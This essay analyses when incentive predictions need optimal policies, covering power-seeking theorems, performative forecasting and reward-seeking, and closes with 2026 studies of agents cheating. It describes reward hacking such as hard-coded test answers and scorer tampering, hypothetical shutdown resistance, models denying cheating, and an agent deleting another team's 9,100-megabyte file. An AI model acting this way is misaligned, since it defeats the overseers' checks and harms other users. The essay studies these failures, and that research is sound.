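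Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Undoing any one of these choices barely changed the recipe's performance ceiling, which varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs. But a ceiling can stay nearly the same under such changes and still be below the optimum. A larger model trained with the same recipe reached a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

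A run can also level off because its remaining problems provide almost no gradient. Under GRPO, a group in which every response is wrong has no effect on the policy. If the success rate on a problem is 0.1%, a group of 16 responses contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time. The reward can then look flat while many solvable problems remain unsolved, much as it stayed near 0.9 in the three-armed bandit while the policy still rarely chose the best arm. Khatri and colleagues also measured reward on 1,000 held-out problems, so a plateau there may reflect poor generalization even if the reward on the training problems is still rising.

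The fitted ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. Cheng and colleagues fitted the first 200 steps of two runs with this curve and with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. The two formulas fitted almost equally well. When they extended the runs to 350 steps, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code leveled off.

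## Which predictions about incentives need the trained policy to be optimal?

Optimal-policy incentive analyses predict a system's behavior from what would maximize its training objective. Some of these predictions fail if the trained policy is even slightly suboptimal, while others need only a much weaker premise, such as that training reinforces whatever earns more reward.

### Incentives in causal diagrams

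*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws decision problems as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, a recommender system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect how often the user clicks, which is the system's reward. The designers want to know whether the system has an incentive to change the user's opinions.

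Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the decision's effect on that variable matters for the expected reward. To test this, we imagine changing only that effect. This incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward. In the recommender's diagram, such a path runs through the user's opinions. The recommender might, for instance, earn more clicks by making users more emotional and therefore easier to predict.

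The phrase "every optimal policy" limits the analysis to optimal policies. If manipulating users would raise the highest possible click rate from 0.50 to 0.52, every optimal policy manipulates them. But a recommender that reaches 0.50 without manipulation is only 0.02 short of the optimum, and the analysis doesn't rule it out. The diagram can't show whether the gap is 0.02 or 0.4 because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it contains no information about the relative strength of incentives.

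We can show that a control incentive is absent without assuming that the policy is optimal. If no path leads from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward, the decision cannot affect the reward by changing those opinions, whatever the policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Training would then not reward changing opinions, although the posts might still change them as a side effect.

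Another kind of incentive is a response incentive, which a variable has if every optimal policy responds to it. Its absence is less reassuring, because a policy that isn't optimal might still respond to the variable. In a second example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects grades, so an accurate predictor responds to race indirectly. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so some optimal predictor ignores it. But a predictor trained on limited data might use gender because of a chance correlation.

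### Why most rewards favor staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes what optimal policies have in common across different rewards. Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. Each of the four final states has a different reward, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the states, and the optimal policy avoids shutdown in 18 of them.

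The general theorems use the same kind of counting. If one option's long-run outcomes include a copy of another's, any reward function that favors the smaller set can be turned into one that favors the larger set by swapping the rewards of matching outcomes. The paper defines a state's power as the average optimal value it offers over many reward functions, adjusted for the state's own reward. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

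"Most" here refers to a count of rearranged reward functions, not to the probability that a developer will choose one. The paper notes that designers usually try to specify a good reward. It also says that "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal" in complex environments, but presents its main conclusions as likely to generalize.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that this may not predict much about behavior. The prediction is stronger when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This limitation is separate from suboptimal training, since even an optimal agent may pass up a small gain in power if pursuing it would set back its goals more than the power would help.

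### A forecaster that changes the outcome

In forecasting, we can compare the incentive at the optimum with what policy gradients do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study forecasts that affect what they predict in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For example, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run may lead readers to withdraw their money. Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts when forecasts cannot affect outcomes. One such rule is based on the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

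Let f(p) be the probability of the event after a forecast of p. The forecast is honest if f(p) = p, which makes it a fixed point. The expected loss is

f(p)(1−p)² + (1−f(p))p²

and its slope is

2(p − f(p)) + (1−2p)f′(p)

The first term favors accuracy, and the second favors forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict. When the forecast is honest, the first term is zero, but the second is zero only if p = ½ or if small changes in the forecast don't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of randomly chosen functions f and any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, almost surely no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and optimal.

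Even a weak influence of the forecast on the event can make a dishonest forecast score best. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.3), the only honest forecast is 0.3, with an expected loss of 0.210. The best-scoring forecast is about 0.233, which gives the event a probability of about 0.287 and an expected loss of 0.207. In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the optimal forecast and the true probabilities. For events with two outcomes, they can design scoring rules that bring the optimal forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, but the stakes then differ enormously between probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule achieves this.

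These results describe a forecaster that maximizes its expected score. To see what training does, suppose that a forecaster can give only three reports.

| Report | Probability of the event after the report | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.49 + 0.70 × 0.09 = 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.05 |

The only honest report is 0.3, but reporting 0.9 gives the lowest loss because it makes the event almost certain. With a separate parameter for each report, this is a three-armed bandit, and exact softmax policy gradient converges to 0.9 from any starting point.

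Now suppose that the policy has only one parameter, with π(p) proportional to exp(θp). Raising θ makes higher reports more likely, and a large enough θ brings the policy as close as we like to always reporting 0.9. The slope of the expected reward, which is minus the loss, is

0.096·π(0.3)π(0.9) + 0.08·π(0.5)π(0.9) − 0.008·π(0.3)π(0.5)

Dividing by 0.008·π(0.3)π(0.5) and writing x for exp(0.2θ), we find that the slope is positive exactly when

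12x² + 10x³ > 1

The two sides are equal at x ≈ 0.262, or θ ≈ −6.7. At that point the probabilities of the reports 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 are about 78%, 20% and 1.4%. From any lower θ, every gradient step lowers θ further, and the policy moves toward always reporting 0.3. If it starts just below that point, its expected loss falls only from about 0.216 to 0.21, even though it began with nearly a 1.4% chance of reporting 0.9, which has an expected loss of 0.05.

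This policy violates the ordering condition for log-linear policies. A single parameter can rank the reports as 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 or in reverse, but their order by reward is 0.9, 0.3, 0.5. If training starts below the threshold, the forecaster learns mostly from the comparison between 0.3 and 0.5, which favors lower reports. If it starts from a uniform policy (θ = 0), the same training leads to 0.9.

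The incentive at the optimum is the same in all these cases, but whether the trained forecaster manipulates the outcome depends on the policy class and the starting point. Here the forecaster is honest only because training failed to converge and the nearby report happens to be honest.

### How close to optimal is close enough?

A prediction about optimal policies can still apply to a suboptimal one if avoiding the predicted behavior would be costly enough. The second-best report in the example has a loss 0.16 higher than the best. A policy whose expected loss is ε above the minimum must therefore report 0.9 with a probability of at least

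1 − ε/0.16

If the loss is 0.09, then ε = 0.04 and the policy reports 0.9 at least 75% of the time. If the loss is 0.21, the bound is zero, so we can conclude nothing about how often the policy reports 0.9.

The same reasoning applies to other behaviors. If every policy that avoids a behavior falls at least Δ short of the optimum, then any policy that falls short by less than Δ must show the behavior at least some of the time. This condition can be demanding. The language-model run ended at least 0.247 below the optimum on its training problems, so the reasoning could apply only to behaviors whose absence would lower the best achievable average reward by more than 0.247.

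Behavior in rare situations is even harder to predict. Suppose an agent faces a possible shutdown in one training episode out of 10,000, and shutting down forfeits that episode's entire reward of 1. Accepting every shutdown then lowers its average reward by only 0.0001. An agent that is 0.001 short of the optimum is very well trained by most standards, but we can't tell from its score whether it would resist shutdown. If shutdown never comes up in training, we can't tell even from a perfect score.

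### Training on past outcomes

Whether a forecaster has an incentive to influence events also depends on how we train it. If we sample a report, publish it and then reward the forecaster according to what happens, the policy gradient includes the report's effect on the event. If we train instead on a fixed set of past outcomes, the forecaster's reports can't change those outcomes, so the slope contains only the accuracy term, 2(p − q), where q is the frequency of the event in the data.

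*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) distinguishes two kinds of solution. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when we account for each model's effect on the data. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, treating those data as fixed. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that the data a stable predictor induces cannot show that it isn't optimal.

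The next table shows the expected loss of each report on data collected while the forecaster was giving one particular report.

| Report used to collect the data | Loss of reporting 0.3 | Loss of reporting 0.5 | Loss of reporting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

In each row, the report that produced the data has the lowest loss. All three reports are therefore stable, although only 0.9 is optimal. A forecaster that starts by always reporting 0.3 and retrains fully on the resulting data will keep reporting 0.3. One that starts at 0.5 will also stay there, even though the event happens 60% of the time, because no available report is closer to 60%.

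When the forecaster can report any probability, stable forecasts are honest. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of the bank-run example with

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If we repeatedly set the new forecast to the frequency that the last one produced, any start below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and any start above 0.6 leads to 0.9. The training does not choose between a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run according to which scores better. The initial forecast decides, and it can still have serious consequences. Honesty is therefore not the same as harmlessness.

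Training on past data removes the incentive to influence outcomes only if no other part of the process selects for influence. Suppose developers train three copies of the forecaster, each stuck at a different report, and deploy the copy with the lowest loss on live events. They will choose the one that reports 0.9, even though each copy's training ignored the effect of its report on the outcome.

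Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of problem experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *present* if a behavior would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would tend to learn that behavior given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner does it. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, limited data, or chance.

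A myopic learner, which gives no weight to later rewards, can hide an incentive. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 now but lowers the next reward by 2. Avoiding the action increases total reward, but a myopic learner learns to take it. An outer training loop that selects among learners by their total reward over many steps reveals the hidden incentive by favoring learners that avoid the action.

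Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built "unit tests", very simple environments in which a learner should readily pursue any incentive that its algorithm reveals. If the learner doesn't pursue an incentive there, that is evidence that the incentive is hidden and not merely hard to learn. They found that adding meta-learning, in which an outer loop tunes the learning process, could reveal incentives for the learner to change the distribution of its own inputs. In a simulated recommender system, strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing that distribution. An incentive analysis therefore has to cover the whole process that selects a model, including the choice between training runs.

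### Predictions that do not need an optimum

Other arguments replace optimality with a weaker assumption. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the counting argument to agents that may be far from optimal but whose decision rules are retargetable. Roughly, a decision rule is retargetable if rearranging its parameters, such as the rewards of different outcomes, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

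The argument in the shutdown example does not depend on the agent being good at maximizing anything. Suppose one of the four final states gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An agent that ends in the rewarded state 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time earns an average of only 0.7 out of a possible 1. It shuts down 70% of the time if shutdown is the rewarded state, but only 10% of the time if any of the other three is, so it usually stays on in three of the four cases. Even an agent that always chose the lowest reward would avoid shutdown in 18 of the 24 arrangements of four different rewards.

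It does depend on the rewards redirecting the agent, and policy-gradient training does not guarantee that. In the 602-state chain, an agent that always starts at the left end could easily learn to collect a reward in a nearby state. If we moved the same reward to the far end, the gradient would be negligible and the agent's behavior would barely change. Rewarding a response that a language model almost never produces may likewise have little effect. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), accordingly predicts that trained agents tend to seek power for most reward settings insofar as they optimize the reward they were trained on.

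Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards the agent received during training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and then faces a new situation in which it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

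*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which an agent was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. Collecting the coin and running to the right both earned full reward in training, so the reward could not determine which goal the agent would learn.

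Krakovna and Kramar's theorem therefore requires training to have produced an agent with a goal that fits the rewards, though the agent need not pursue the reward itself. A policy stuck at a bad solution may not have such a goal. The forecaster that settles on 0.3 acts as if it preferred reporting 0.3 to reporting 0.9, even though 0.9 would earn more reward.

The least demanding premise is that training makes rewarded behavior more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) argues that a policy with misaligned goals could behave well during training because it expects supervisors to penalize misbehavior. The high reward would then reinforce the misaligned goals that led to the good behavior. This argument requires such goals to arise first, but it doesn't require the policy to be optimal at any stage.

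If a model either cheats on a task or works honestly, and cheating earns more reward on average, then cheating has a positive advantage. Every exact gradient step on a softmax policy therefore makes cheating more common. When training uses sampled attempts instead, it can reinforce cheating only if the model cheats at least once.

With more than two behaviors, training can make a model cheat even when the optimal policy is honest. Suppose a coding task gives the following rewards.

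| Behavior | Reward | Starting probability | First gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task properly | 1 | 0.001 | +0.0007 |
| Hard-code the answers to the tests | 0.9 | 0.05 | +0.028 |
| Try honestly and fail | 0.3 | 0.949 | −0.029 |

Every optimal policy solves the task properly. But cheating is initially much more common than proper solutions, so the parameter for cheating rises about 40 times as fast as the one for solving the task properly. With exact gradients and small steps, by the time the model cheats in 99% of attempts, the probability of a proper solution has fallen by about half, to 0.05%. Training with exact gradients would eventually find the proper solution, but if the developers stop when the reward levels off near 0.9, they will have a model that cheats almost every time.

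A system can therefore be unsafe even if its training cannot reach an optimum. In this example, the incentive analysis correctly describes the optimal policy, and the danger comes from training's failure to reach it. A suboptimal system can also be very capable, like the Go programs that beat human professionals but lose to simple adversaries.

### Is reward the target?

These arguments all concern what a policy does. Whether trained agents pursue reward for its own sake is a separate dispute. Alexander Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward in policy-gradient training mainly strengthens the computations that led to it. If a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, this reinforces the robot's habits of recognizing and collecting trash. The robot may later learn that the button causes reward, but that does not mean it will want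 to press the button.

Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must select for agents that want reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal, so we can't tell from a high score which of these motives the robot has.

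The essay dismisses convergence theorems, arguing that real agents will not explore every action. The objection is partly right, since the theorems' guarantees depend on coverage. But if training does explore the button and pressing it earns the most reward, a nearly optimal policy must press it often, whatever its motive. If the button is unavailable in training, even earning the highest possible reward there doesn't constrain what a policy does when it later encounters one.

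Critics reply that a simple training algorithm can produce an agent that does track reward. In the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, gwern describes a bandit with two arms, only one of which gives a reward. A network with no inputs learns through REINFORCE to choose the left arm. If the arms then swap rewards and training stops, it keeps choosing left. But a recurrent network, which has a memory, can learn from many such swaps while receiving its past rewards as input. It then switches arms after a few failures, perhaps five, without any further change to its weights.

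In Everitt and colleagues' terms, past rewards have a response incentive in this task because they indicate which arm now gives reward. The network without inputs cannot respond to past rewards, however well we train it, but the recurrent network can, and the best policies do. The policy class and the training tasks therefore determine whether a high score requires an agent to follow changes in reward.

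The example still doesn't establish that the recurrent network values reward. As gwern notes, a short fixed rule that switches arms when recent rewards are low could replace the network. Such a rule responds to reward without any evident goal. Others in the discussion point to systems that explicitly pursue reward, such as best-of-N sampling and AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which searches for moves with the highest predicted chance of winning. Neither example shows what a policy network learns when it has no such search built in.

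Turner has since acknowledged that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, which the original essay did not account for. A model can therefore think about how to please a grader early in training, and training can reinforce those thoughts. Turner still expects that ordinary training will not produce agents that reliably choose reward over completing the task.

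Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test, developed with OpenAI, for whether a model pursues the grader's approval or the intended task. Models with either aim behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so the training reward can't distinguish them in those cases. The researchers therefore train the model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the two aims conflict. If the model's behavior follows the new beliefs, this is evidence that its behavior depends on what it expects the grader to reward.

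Even then, the model may value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models mostly seek the grader's approval for its own sake. Such a model might behave well under supervision but unpredictably when there is no clear grader.

### Cheating in current models

Models need not be optimal to exploit flaws in their tasks, and evidence from 2026 shows that they often do. In December, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed results for 20 models on a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that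 was supposed to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. We can't infer from these differences which model came closest to maximizing its training reward, because developers train their models on different tasks with different rewards. The same rate could come from a nearly optimal policy under one reward and a poor one under another. A model with a low rate may have been trained with effective penalties for cheating, while one with a high rate may have been rewarded for cheating or may have carried habits from training over to new tasks.

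*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute counted an action as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule, and did not prompt any model to cheat. An automated monitor reviewed the models' reasoning and actions. The institute treats its estimates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

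Behavior can also change greatly without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Wanting acceptance could explain why agents copied an accepted cheat, but it does not easily explain why most also copied a cheat labeled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen only an empty record.
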